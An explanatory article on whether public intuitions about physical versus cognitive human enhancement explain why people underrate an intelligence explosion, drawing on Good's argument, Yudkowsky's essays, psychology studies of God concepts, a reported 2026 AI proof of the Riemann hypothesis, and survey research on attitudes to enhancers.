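# Public intuitions about physical and cognitive human enhancement

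## Physical enhancement, cognitive enhancement and the intelligence explosion

Human enhancement raises a healthy person's capacity above its typical level. The capacity may be physical, such as strength or lifespan, or cognitive, such as memory or reasoning. Philosophers, doctors and sports authorities have long argued over which enhancements to allow. A separate debate, mostly among people who study artificial intelligence, is about the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence caused by minds that improve their own design or build better successors.

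A common claim is that people underrate an intelligence explosion because they readily accept the idea of stronger or longer-lived humans but struggle with the idea of humans who make themselves smarter. The claim has two parts, and either could be true without the other. People might respond quite differently to physical and cognitive enhancement but base their expectations of machines on something else. They might also underrate an intelligence explosion for reasons unrelated to enhancement, such as doubting that computers can think. No single study seems to test both parts together, so the evidence comes from research done for other purposes.

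### Restoration and enhancement

The working definition of enhancement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) covers biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Restoration returns an impaired capacity to its typical level. The same operation can be either, depending on how it is used. For example, ankle-strengthening surgery is restoration when a cyclist has injured the joint, but enhancement when the cyclist's ankles are healthy and the aim is a competitive advantage.

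Physical enhancement improves strength, stamina, resistance to disease or length of life, as when a healthy gym-goer takes anabolic steroids to build muscle. Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention, learning or reasoning. A cup of coffee before an exam is an everyday example. Like ankle surgery, drugs that act on the mind can be used for treatment or enhancement. Doctors prescribe Ritalin for attention deficit disorder, and some students without the disorder take it to sharpen their focus. Pew Research Center's *Human Enhancement* (2016) describes both steroids and Ritalin as attempts to improve on nature that have so far had fairly modest results.

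Some philosophers define cognitive enhancement to include much more than drugs and surgery. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) counts anything that extends the core capacities of the mind, whether it works inside the head or outside it. Its prime example is schooling, and it also includes meditation, computers, the World Wide Web and peer review. Hardly anyone objects to these. Controversy starts with what the paper calls unconventional means, such as drugs, implants and genetic engineering. To be plausible, the claim about public intuitions has to concern changes to the brain itself, or gains far larger than schooling gives, rather than cognitive enhancement in general, since nearly every country makes schooling compulsory.

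The line between restoration and enhancement is also unclear in some cases that matter for the comparison. On one standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry examines, health means being able to do what people of similar age and sex can typically do. A vaccine that raises resistance to a disease above the normal range then looks like an enhancement, though most people regard it as ordinary medicine. Similarly, a drug that gave an 80-year-old the memory she had at 40 would restore her relative to her own past but enhance her relative to other 80-year-olds. Anyone comparing a popular physical intervention with an unpopular cognitive one therefore has to check that both are restorations or both are enhancements, because otherwise the contrast may show only that people approve of medicine.

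### Four things that "accepting" an enhancement can mean

The word "accept" is also ambiguous. Someone who accepts an enhancement may merely find it conceivable, meaning that she can coherently imagine a person who has it. She may also think that somebody could really bring it about, perhaps by a certain date, that it is desirable for herself or for others, or that it would have large consequences. These judgments can differ. For example, cinema audiences can easily imagine Captain America, a fictional soldier whom scientists turn into a superhuman, but few of them expect the army to produce such a soldier.

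Surveys on life extension show that imagining an enhancement, wanting it and expecting it are separate judgements. In 2013, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* asked American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. A majority, 56%, said no, yet 68% thought that most other people would want them. These figures total 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have held both views. These people could picture the treatment well enough to predict that others would want it. About half of respondents thought radical life extension would be bad for society, although 73%, according to Quartz's *Americans don’t want to live to be 120*, did not expect it to be an issue by 2050.

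Acceptance here means willingness to use an enhancement or let others use it, and grasp means the ability to picture an enhancement and reason about its consequences. A person can have either without the other. Someone who would turn down a brain implant, as 66% of Americans told Pew in 2016 they would, may still understand what it would do. Someone may also agree to take a pill that doubles intelligence without considering what the world would be like if everyone took it.

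The popular claim tends to shift from acceptance to understanding. Its first half, about stronger and longer-lived humans, seems to be about whether people accept enhancement, while its second half, about "struggling" with smarter humans, seems to be about whether people understand it. The conclusion that people underrate an intelligence explosion depends on a failure of understanding. Underrating one means misjudging how likely it is or how much it would change, and a person can do that whether or not she would welcome the result.

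### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than most of the technology now associated with it. The British statistician I. J. Good had it in outline before 1960: Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that later writers cite comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few sentences, and its steps are these:

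1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines even better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, so the improvement would repeat, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

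Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Good's argument depends largely on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing such machines. A machine that surpassed people only at chess would not start an intelligence explosion, because playing chess does not produce chess machines. The third step also rests on a comparison that Good left unstated. If people can design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to design a better machine.

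The argument is open to attack at its fourth step. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, which is too strong, because each generation may be a better designer than the last and still find the next improvement harder to make. If every gain were half the size of the one before, the process could go on forever without the total reaching twice the first gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this the central issue in *New report* (2013), his summary of a long paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion. He asked what return an investment in cognition brings, whether a mind can reinvest that return in making itself smarter, and whether the process then dies out or explodes. Good's premises establish that a loop of self-improvement exists, which is important, but they do not establish that it would lead to an explosion.

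In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) lists other things that could stop the loop: an upper limit to intelligence, diminishing returns, natural catastrophe, deliberate prevention and disinclination. He considers disinclination the most likely of these, though not very likely. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid growth in computing resources. A mind that runs a thousand times faster does more thinking in a day, but it is not obviously more intelligent. Hutter points out that the members of a simulated society might not notice if everything in it sped up evenly.

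### Why smarter humans fit the argument and stronger humans do not

Good wrote about machines, but the form of his argument doesn't require them. Suppose a biochemist takes a drug that improves her reasoning and working memory. Devising such drugs requires both, so she is now somewhat better at devising the next one. If she succeeds and takes it, she becomes better still at devising the one after that. This is cognitive self-enhancement, in which the gains from each cognitive enhancement are used to devise the next.

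The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce expects people to edit their own genetic code, first single genes, then clusters, then hundreds at a time, with specialised AI helping them find the faults. He calls this a positive feedback loop and thinks it will lead to superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks.

If the biochemist's muscle strength doubled instead, she could move the laboratory freezer by herself, but she would be no better at the chemistry needed to develop the next muscle drug. Her added strength would not improve the process that produced it, so any further gain would have to come from that same unimproved process. The same would be true of a hundred strong biochemists. Strength could keep rising as long as somebody kept inventing treatments, but being stronger would not make it rise any faster.

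A longer lifespan, which the popular claim usually groups with strength, is a physical enhancement that can feed back into research. A scientist who stayed healthy to 150 would have many more working years and could spend some of them on extending life further. Better stamina or fewer illnesses would help in the same way, but less. These enhancements would give the scientist more time to work, however, without making them more inventive.

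Not every cognitive gain helps people invent further enhancements either, because the gain has to improve the abilities that invention uses. Its breadth can also matter more than its size. Bostrom and Roache report that memory tricks can raise performance on a specific memorisation task by 1,000% or more, while the drugs of their day typically added 10–20% on some laboratory test. But being able to recite the order of a shuffled pack of cards doesn't help someone invent a better trick. A drug that slightly improves everything that draws on working memory might make them a better researcher.

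The human loop would also be slow if it relied on genetic changes to embryos. A scientist who took an effective pill could go back to work the next day, but a genetically enhanced child couldn't contribute to research until they had grown up and trained, so each round would last a generation. Hutter thinks that physical and biological limits probably rule out a runaway process based on drugs or genetic engineering, because the capacity of a human brain is bounded. If people joined their brains to computers, he argues, the growth would take place in the artificial part, until the biological part became superfluous. These objections concern how far and how fast human self-enhancement could go, but the process would still resemble the one in Good's argument, and this resemblance makes public intuitions about smarter humans relevant to machines.

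Public intuitions about cognitive enhancement are hard to interpret because a person's comfort or discomfort with the idea does not by itself show whether they understand it. Someone who thinks of a smarter human as like a stronger one, the same person with one quality increased, may accept the idea at once and miss how cognitive enhancement differs from physical enhancement. Someone who finds the idea disturbing may have noticed that difference.

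### Three explanations

If people do respond differently to stronger bodies and smarter minds, there are at least three possible explanations. The first is that people lack examples of much greater intelligence. Everyone has seen animals stronger than any human, but nobody has met a mind far greater than a human one, and fiction is little help because writers find it hard to create characters smarter than themselves, as Muehlhauser (2011) observes in *Plenty of Room Above Us*. The second is that people can picture smarter humans but object to changing the mind because they think it threatens fairness, authenticity or human nature more than changing the body does. The third is that people are responding to a real difference, since intelligence, unlike strength, does not lie on a single scale that a person or a machine could move up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial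 Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, where they reject linear models of intelligence.

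## The view that people lack examples of greater minds

People can picture a stronger or longer-lived human by thinking of an elephant or a tortoise, but no known species can help them picture a much more intelligent one. If that is why they struggle with the idea, they find it hard to understand rather than hard to accept, and it should become easier as examples appear.

### Yudkowsky's scale of minds

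Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this view in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In his lectures on the intelligence explosion, he often drew a line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. He explained that intelligence looks like this in everyday life because people deal socially only with other people. He contrasted this with a longer line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sat near its left end, and the rest was blank.

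He put the two men close together because their brains have the same parts. Einstein may have had a few minor genetic advantages, but the village idiot's brain is far more like Einstein's than like a chimpanzee's. He added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had read at the age of twelve about Jupiter Brains, imaginary computers the size of a planet, and expected to find minds like these at the far right. He admitted that reasoning from fictional cases is a fallacy, though he suspected that science fiction helps people think about the future. His reliance on fiction somewhat supports his view that people lack examples of greater minds, since even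 he had to take his from novels.

The diagram has weaknesses. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of brain parts would put the mouse next to Einstein too. Another commenter, bob unwin9, gave a better reason for placing the two men together: both learned their native language without lessons, can work out what other people want and believe, and know how ordinary objects behave. But the gap between them is enormous when measured by contributions to physics, and Hofstadter may have been thinking of a measure like that.

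The large space to the right of Einstein in the diagram is also an assumption. Humans could occupy a short stretch of the scale and still be close to its upper end. Yudkowsky's argument does show that everyday experience covers only that stretch, so people can't judge from experience how much room there is above them.

### Judging a mind from below

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that it is "hard to distinguish the grades above your own". He recalled telling a man who was eager to help him make advanced AI safe that he was nowhere near able enough. The man replied that if a master's degree in chemistry wasn't enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anybody. The man apparently could not see how many levels of ability lay above his own. Yudkowsky thought the same problem affects people at the very top, and asked whether the best physicist in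 ancient Greece could have pictured Newton.

It is much easier to judge strength greater than one's own than intelligence greater than one's own. A weak spectator can see that one weightlifter has raised 200 kilograms and another only 150, although she could lift neither barbell. To rank two mathematicians far better than her, she would have to rely on prizes or other mathematicians' opinions, because she couldn't follow their work. People might therefore fail to appreciate a greater mind even if they met one. On Yudkowsky's account, a zoo chimpanzee that sees humans every day still can't tell which of them are clever.

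Yudkowsky has also reported that people would happily discuss AI that was duller than a human, or even slightly smarter, but called strongly superhuman AI "pseudoscience" when he brought it up. A lack of examples could explain this, since most people have known a brilliant colleague, who is something like a slightly superhuman mind, but have never met anyone like a strongly superhuman one. However, this is one man's account of his own conversations, and someone who thinks that intelligence has an upper limit, or that each improvement is harder than the last, would also have a reason to accept slightly superhuman AI and reject the strongly superhuman kind.

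### The trouble with writing smarter characters

Science-fiction writers face this problem whenever they invent a character cleverer than themselves. In the 1960s Vernor Vinge submitted a story about a superintelligent character to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang says in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* that Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

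Chiang describes how other writers avoided the difficulty, often by killing the superintelligent character. The boy genius in J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics generally consider the first novel about superhuman intelligence, dies before he can do much. The superhumans in two later stories die or regress before they can carry out their plans to conquer humankind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Intelligence* notes that readers of such stories often have to take the character's intelligence on trust. It describes starting with a character of low intelligence as a more successful method. In Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon", an operation gradually turns a man with an intellectual disability into a genius, so for much of the story his intelligence is rising through a range that readers know.

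Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, later applied Campbell's point to the real future. He wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully from technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their extrapolations sooner or later produced minds whose actions they could not work out. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running much faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence covered only the weak kind.

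Writers who try to make superintelligence vivid tend to resort to the weak kind. To show how much a superintelligence could deduce from very little evidence, Yudkowsky wrote a story about a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins who think for decades. He explained that if he had described a machine looking through a webcam, readers would have wondered how it could understand a picture at all. In a TED talk summarised in *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris imagined a machine no smarter than a team of MIT researchers but about a million times faster, which would do 20,000 years of human-level work in a week. Both examples can persuade people that superintelligence would matter, but they replace a greater mind with a very large amount of ordinary human thought, and so leave out any difference in the quality of the thinking.

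The blogger James Wallace Harris disagrees that greater minds are so hard to imagine. In a 2025 post on Classics of Science Fiction, he called the idea behind Campbell's rejection "silly", since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. He listed enhanced humans who are easy to picture, such as the people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* who need less sleep and so have more time to learn and work. These characters are only modestly enhanced, so they fit Yudkowsky's report that people have no trouble with small steps.

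Harris's comparison with space travel is a stronger point. A writer can describe what a mind achieves without knowing what it is like to have that mind, and achievements are what matter in judging an intelligence explosion. The online essay *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* gives the example of aircraft. NASA's X-43, one of the fastest ever built, flew at about 3.3 kilometres per second. That is a tiny fraction of the speed of light, so a reader can see, without imagining a better engineer's thoughts, that such an engineer would have plenty of room for improvement.

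### Understanding without alarm

Sam Harris was more concerned with what people feel than with what they can imagine. He opened his talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* by saying he would discuss "a failure of intuition". He thought the scenario he described was terrifying and likely, but predicted that most of the audience would find it "kind of cool". He said most people seem unable to "marshal an appropriate emotional response" to the danger. In 2017 he told the US broadcaster NPR that he had the same trouble.

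Harris was giving talks about the argument, so his trouble was plainly not a failure to grasp it in the sense used here. It is also unclear whether more examples would have helped him. Few people worry about asteroid impacts, even though many museums display dinosaur skeletons.

The essay about making superintelligence concrete nevertheless blames the lack of a good example. Its author wrote that Einstein gives people a concrete picture of human genius, but that superintelligence has no equivalent. Yudkowsky often mentions financial markets and the chess program Stockfish, which ordinary people cannot expect to outguess. The author found these examples too narrow, because a listener has to extrapolate from one skill to every human activity. When a commenter recommended Yudkowsky's story about the civilisation of Einsteins, the author replied that they had already watched an animated version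 and forgotten it.

### Gods as examples of greater minds

One objection is that people have imagined greater minds for thousands of years. Chiang notes that Western thinkers since at least Plato have ranked living things on a Great Chain of Being, with humans above animals, angels above humans and God at the top. People who have never met a greater mind may still have grown up hearing about one that knows everything. It is unclear whether they can reason about such a mind or only describe it.

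In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil tested this on university students. They suspected that students asked directly about God would give the answers they thought theologically correct, so they added a memory task. The students listened to eight short stories in which God acts. After each one, they heard a list of statements and had about two seconds per statement to decide whether the story had included that information.

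In one story, a boy gets his leg trapped in a river and prays while God is answering another prayer in another part of the world. Before long, God pushes a rock aside and frees the boy. One test statement was that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. This was not in the story, and a God who can do many things at once would not need to finish one prayer before answering another. A student who "remembered" it had presumably pictured God doing one thing at a time.

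On the questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God knows everything, reads minds and can do several mental tasks at once. In the memory task, however, they usually misremembered the stories as giving God human limits. They correctly rejected only 38.8% of the statements that described such limits, but were right about 86.2% of the ordinary facts in the stories.

Barrett and Keil repeated the task with 15 other students, replacing God with Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer of the year 4093. Its sensors cover every square centimetre of the Earth, and it can read minds and do many things at once. All but one of the students got full marks in a quiz on this description, but the students then rejected only 49.1% of the statements that gave Uncomp human limits. Some remembered it moving about, although the description had said that its parts do not move.

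To test whether poor memory caused these mistakes, Barrett and Keil gave 81 new students the printed stories and as much time as they liked. The table shows how accurately each group rejected the humanlike statements, as a percentage of its accuracy on ordinary facts.

| Character in the stories | Preparation | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | None | 46.1% |
| God | Instruction to think of God as radically different from a human | 55.9% |
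| God | None | 62.2% |
| God | Students rated statements about God's unlimited powers | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings | Students read a description of the beings' unlimited powers and could look back at it | 92.5% |

The differences between the first three groups were not statistically significant, so telling students that God was nothing like a human had no detectable effect. The students who read about invented beings did far better. They could reason about a mind without human limits as long as they had a list of its powers in front of them. In a final study, 13 students retold four of the stories in their own words, and half of the 52 retellings added human limits to God. One student wrote that a jet was so loud that God couldn't hear the birds.

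The historian of religion Peter Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argued that the stories themselves encouraged these mistakes. The river story links God's two tasks with the words "though" and "before long". These words make sense only if answering a distant prayer would normally delay someone, so a competent reader infers that God has one location and limited attention. Westh also thought that the description of the invented beings strongly suggested that they did not have these limits.

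His criticism weakens the claim that the students had a humanlike God in mind before they heard the stories. But a few ordinary words were still enough to make them forget the unlimited mind they had just described. If the word "though" can change how people think about God, everyday language about what an AI "wants" or "is working on" could have a similar effect on how they think about AI.

People also differ a great deal. Shtulman and Rattner (2018) note in *Theories of God* that individual accuracy in Barrett and Keil's research ranged from 27% to 91%. In their own survey, 275 American undergraduates decided which of twelve human properties God has. On average, students chose 2.4 of the four mental properties but only 0.6 of the four biological ones, such as eating and sneezing. People seem to find it easier to imagine God without a human body than without a human mind. But the comparison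 is rough because the mental properties included seeing and thinking, which a vastly superior mind might well do too.

Belief in God is in any case an imperfect test of whether people can imagine superintelligence. The stories were about attention, location and the senses, so the students never had to consider how God would solve a problem no human had solved. An all-knowing being doesn't need to solve problems, because it already knows the answers. Religion may have given people the idea of a greater mind, but an intelligence explosion requires a mind that improves itself, and the Great Chain of Being was fixed. Chiang points out that nobody expected humans to turn into angels, and he thinks that before Darwin, people couldn't imagine humanity as a point on a line that might continue.

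### An example from mathematics

If people lack examples of greater minds, AI may now be providing them. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed, and for 167 years nobody could prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed the next day that it was correct, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

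There is some reason to see a greater mind at work here, at least within mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating thought at first glance that the proof's ideas were "completely different", whereas an OpenAI model's proof of a weaker version in October had used many familiar ones. In the blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude to the right starting point, after which it "began to leave me in awe". His impression counts for more than an outsider's because he was an expert in the subject and watched the work as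 it happened.

Other mathematicians described the achievement differently. *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, on the blog Off the Kuff, quotes a press report in which Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. This comparison gives Alpöge some of the credit for choosing the route. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, in The Week, reports that Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which she said would be a triumph of helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. Cheng was asking whether the proof counts as mathematics, but her comparison also applies to the question about minds, since a helicopter can reach the summit before every climber without being any good at climbing.

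A human may also have been close to a solution. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considered it credible, although Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If the proof holds up, one very persistent person could have solved the problem, and Claude's advantage may have been mostly speed, which would make it an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

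The proof is a better result than any human had managed, which is good evidence of superhuman ability in at least part of mathematics. It is much weaker evidence of superintelligence, which would not be confined to one field. Understanding AI raised the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

The case also shows that people can recognise a superhuman result without understanding the thinking behind it. Lean lets people confirm that a proof is correct even if they could never produce one like it, roughly as a barbell lets them confirm a lift they could never match. Conrad thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand himself. The public understands far less of it and has to take Claude's ability on trust, much as readers do with the geniuses of science fiction.

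More examples may not be enough to correct people's expectations, however. AI helped to solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems between September and late November 2026. Forecasters had some reason to discount these examples, since AI might have been solving only the problems that happened to suit it. But according to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, they were still predicting that it would remain unproved until 2035, about nine years too late.

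## The view that people object to changing the mind

People may understand cognitive enhancement well enough and still not want it. Someone might refuse a memory pill because she fears it would change who she is, make her successes less her own, give her an unfair advantage, force her colleagues to take it too, or harm her health. If these fears explain the unease about smarter humans, better examples of great minds would do little to remove it. But several of them also apply to steroids, so they can explain why people treat steroids and memory pills differently only if people find them stronger objections to changing the mind than to changing the body.

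### The traits people want to leave alone

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. An online survey of 357 students covered 19 traits. The researchers also asked people to rate how fundamental each trait was to personal identity. The more fundamental a trait seemed, the less willing people were to enhance it. The table gives the ranking from Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008).

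| Group | Traits, from less to more fundamental |
|---|---|
| Least fundamental eight | Reflexes, rote memory, wakefulness, foreign language ability, maths ability, episodic memory (memory for events), concentration, music ability |
| Middle three | Absent-mindedness, self-control, creativity |
| Most fundamental eight | Emotional recovery, relaxation, social comfort, motivation, mood, self-confidence, empathy, kindness |

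Concentration and both kinds of memory fall in the least fundamental group. Only reflexes, the most physical trait on the list, ranked below rote memory. People did want to protect the self, but they distinguished mental abilities from character rather than mind from body. A biochemist who wanted a better memory and more mathematical ability to help her design drugs would be asking for the changes that people mind least. People might hesitate more over creativity and motivation, which she also needs for her research. The list omits general intelligence, so it is hard to say where people would have ranked it.

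The students seem to have used different standards for themselves and for the law. They most often gave authenticity as their reason for refusing a drug, but considered competition and fairness when deciding which drugs should be banned. How moral they thought an enhancement was strongly predicted whether they wanted it legalised, but not whether they would take it.

Their reluctance also disappeared when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it. More people were interested, and they no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental traits. This may mean that the objection was shallow, or that people were afraid of becoming someone else and took the slogan as reassurance that they wouldn't.

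There are other ways to read the ranking. The economist Robin Hanson concluded on Overcoming Bias that few people want to improve their empathy, self-confidence or self-control. Philosophy, et cetera (2009) replied that the study did not support the claim about empathy, and that a person could want more empathy without wanting to get it from a pill. One of Hanson's commenters suggested that people don't like to admit they lack kindness but aren't ashamed of a poor memory for lists. People may also not care much about becoming better people. In later research described by the British Psychological Society, Goodwin and the psychologist Jessie Sun found that moral improvement was a low priority.

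Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, tested the eight most and eight least fundamental traits from the earlier ranking with a different technology. This was a fictional brain stimulator called Ceremode, which had no side effects but was in short supply. They asked 449 people how likely they would be to use it on themselves and 445 others how likely they would be to use it on other people. Overall, people were as willing to change the most fundamental traits as the least fundamental ones, which the researchers described as contrary to the earlier work on drugs.

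That average combines two opposite tendencies. The study's regression implies that people choosing for others favoured the fundamental traits by about 0.18 points on a five-point scale, while people choosing for themselves favoured the less fundamental ones by about 0.17 points. Riis and colleagues had asked only about the self, so the two studies largely agree. Both effects were smaller than the preference for repairing a damaged ability over enhancing a healthy one, which was about 0.4 points.

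### Becoming someone else

The drugs in these studies would have made modest changes. A much larger change raises the question of whether the same person would still exist afterward. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, traces this worry to Aristotle, who asked whether you should wish for your friend to become a god. Although this sounds like the best thing you could wish for him, a god would not be the same person, so you would be wishing for your friend to vanish and a god to take his place.

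Walker applies this to people who want to become posthuman, with minds as far above ours as ours are above those of apes. A right to enhance yourself covers only changes you survive. Someone who asked to become a giant bacterium would be asking to die, even if the bacterium contained every molecule of her body. If becoming posthuman also means dying, the right to control your own body does not cover it.

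Walker thinks people could survive the change. He imagines a disease that slowly destroys his body while scientists from Mars replace each part, including the neurons, with a device that works equally well. By the end he is no longer a biological human, but everyone who knows him takes him for the same person. He also suggests that the speed of the change may matter. Nobody thinks a baby has died when it becomes an adult, so a person who grew wiser over several decades might survive too.

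This objection comes closest to explaining why people would accept stronger bodies but not much smarter minds. In Walker's story, a person can lose their whole body, provided the mind keeps working as before. However, the objection applies only to very large changes, and the students who considered memory pills did not have to consider changes that large. Walker's point about speed would also be least reassuring in an intelligence explosion, which is rapid by definition.

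### Effort and authenticity

*Public Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement* (Fitz, Nadler and colleagues, 2013) offers the most direct evidence that the public understands the moral arguments. The researchers randomly gave each of 4,011 people in the United States and Canada one of 22 short stories about a person using an enhancer. The stories differed in small details, such as who had paid for the drug, so the researchers could see which details changed people's judgements. They concluded that the public could understand the four main concerns ethicists raise (safety, pressure, fairness and authenticity) but still cautiously accepted cognitive enhancement.

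People considered a performance less authentic if the person had taken an enhancer. They also thought that someone who succeeded without a drug deserved a promotion more than someone who succeeded with one. But they preferred a drug user who succeeded to someone who took nothing and failed.

Opinion in other research is divided. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 40 studies and found that in most of them, a little over half of respondents thought these drugs reduced effort or made an achievement less authentic. In a German survey by Schildmann and colleagues, two-thirds of students considered work done on such drugs less commendable. But some participants in focus groups and interviews said that a student on Ritalin still has to do the studying.

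Schelle and colleagues distinguish activities that people value for their own sake, such as climbing a mountain for pleasure, from those where only the result matters. If a drug helped a chemist find a treatment for cancer, few patients would complain that she had found it too easily. The objection therefore has little force against using smarter people to invent things, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. It applies strongly to a cyclist on steroids, so it doesn't separate cognitive from physical enhancement either.

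### Fairness

Part of the value of intelligence is positional, meaning that it depends on other people having less. If one applicant to medical school takes a drug and comes top in the entrance exam, she gets a place that would have gone to someone else. If every applicant takes it and all scores rise equally, nobody gains a place. Future patients might still benefit because their doctors would learn more, and that benefit is not positional.

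Strength is partly positional, since it helps a wrestler only if he is stronger than his opponents but helps someone move furniture however strong other people are. A longer life is hardly positional at all, because an extra decade is still worth having when other people get one too. Concern about positional advantage could therefore explain why people would accept longer lives more readily than higher intelligence, but not why they would also accept greater strength more readily.

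Many people consider cognitive enhancers unfair. Schelle and colleagues report that 60% of 372 American students in a survey by Bossaer and colleagues thought the drugs gave users an unfair advantage. German students surveyed by Dubljević and colleagues judged using them to improve academic performance to be morally worse than plagiarism or cheating in an exam. But when Dodge and colleagues had about 1,200 male American students compare drug use in sport with drug use in study, the respondents rated the athletes as the bigger cheats. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people objected less to enhancing the body.

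People also care who gets the advantage. Sabini and Monterosso's 185 American respondents thought it fairer to give a drug only to the worst-performing 10% of students than to everyone or to the top 10%. Schildmann and colleagues found that 27% of German students approved of enhancers for weaker classmates and 57% for old people whose minds were declining. Fitz and colleagues' respondents thought it less fair for a student to buy an enhancer with her parents' money than with money she had earned.

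These judgements seem to treat a drug for people at the bottom as closer to medicine. But the line between restoration and enhancement is unclear here too. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that cognitive capacity follows a bell curve, so it would be arbitrary to call people abnormal if they fall two standard deviations below the average.

### Pressure to keep up

If enough people took an enhancement drug, others might have to take it to keep their jobs. Forlini and Racine heard this worry in focus groups with 65 Canadian students, parents and healthcare providers. All three groups thought that taking the drugs should be a personal choice, but that competition could influence it. Parents feared that taking them would become a new standard.

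People object even when the pressure would serve a good purpose. Maslen and colleagues asked 80 students in Britain whether people such as pilots and doctors might have a moral obligation to enhance their performance, and only one agreed.

Few students say that they would give in to such pressure. In a survey by Franke and colleagues, fewer than 10% of 1,547 German students said they would take enhancers because others did. Of 6,275 Swiss students surveyed by Maier and colleagues, fewer than 3% thought that other people's use would justify taking them, while over 66% thought that better learning would. Schelle and colleagues suggest that students feel pressure from seeing others do better, rather than from knowing that others take enhancers. Students may also underestimate how much their rivals influence them.

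People who worry about this pressure have already thought beyond the first user to a world in which many people are enhanced, which is part of understanding the consequences of cognitive enhancement. But they usually imagine only that everyone will take the drug to keep up, and don't consider that some enhanced people might use their improved abilities to invent a stronger one.

### Safety

Worry about safety is the most ordinary reason for refusing an enhancer and perhaps the most important. Most of the students Franke and colleagues surveyed would consider taking one only if they were assured it was safe. Scheske and Schnall surveyed students at a British university and found that moral objections came mostly from worries about safety. The riskier the drug seemed, the more the students condemned it. They also objected more to artificial substances than to natural ones, and more to injections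 than to pills.

In Dutch focus groups run by Schuijff and Brom, fewer people would consider taking methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, after they had learned more about its effects and risks. This suggests that people don't refuse enhancers only because they don't understand them. But an Australian survey by Partridge and colleagues found that people who had used enhancers, or knew someone who had, were twice as likely to find them acceptable. Experience may have reassured these people, or they may have been more tolerant of drugs to begin with.

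Steroids are dangerous too, so worries about safety would lead people to prefer physical enhancement only if they thought the brain was easier to damage or harder to repair. When YouGov asked its panel about medicines, 65% said they would take one to become faster or stronger, and 64% said they would take one to become smarter.

### How little the size of the gain matters

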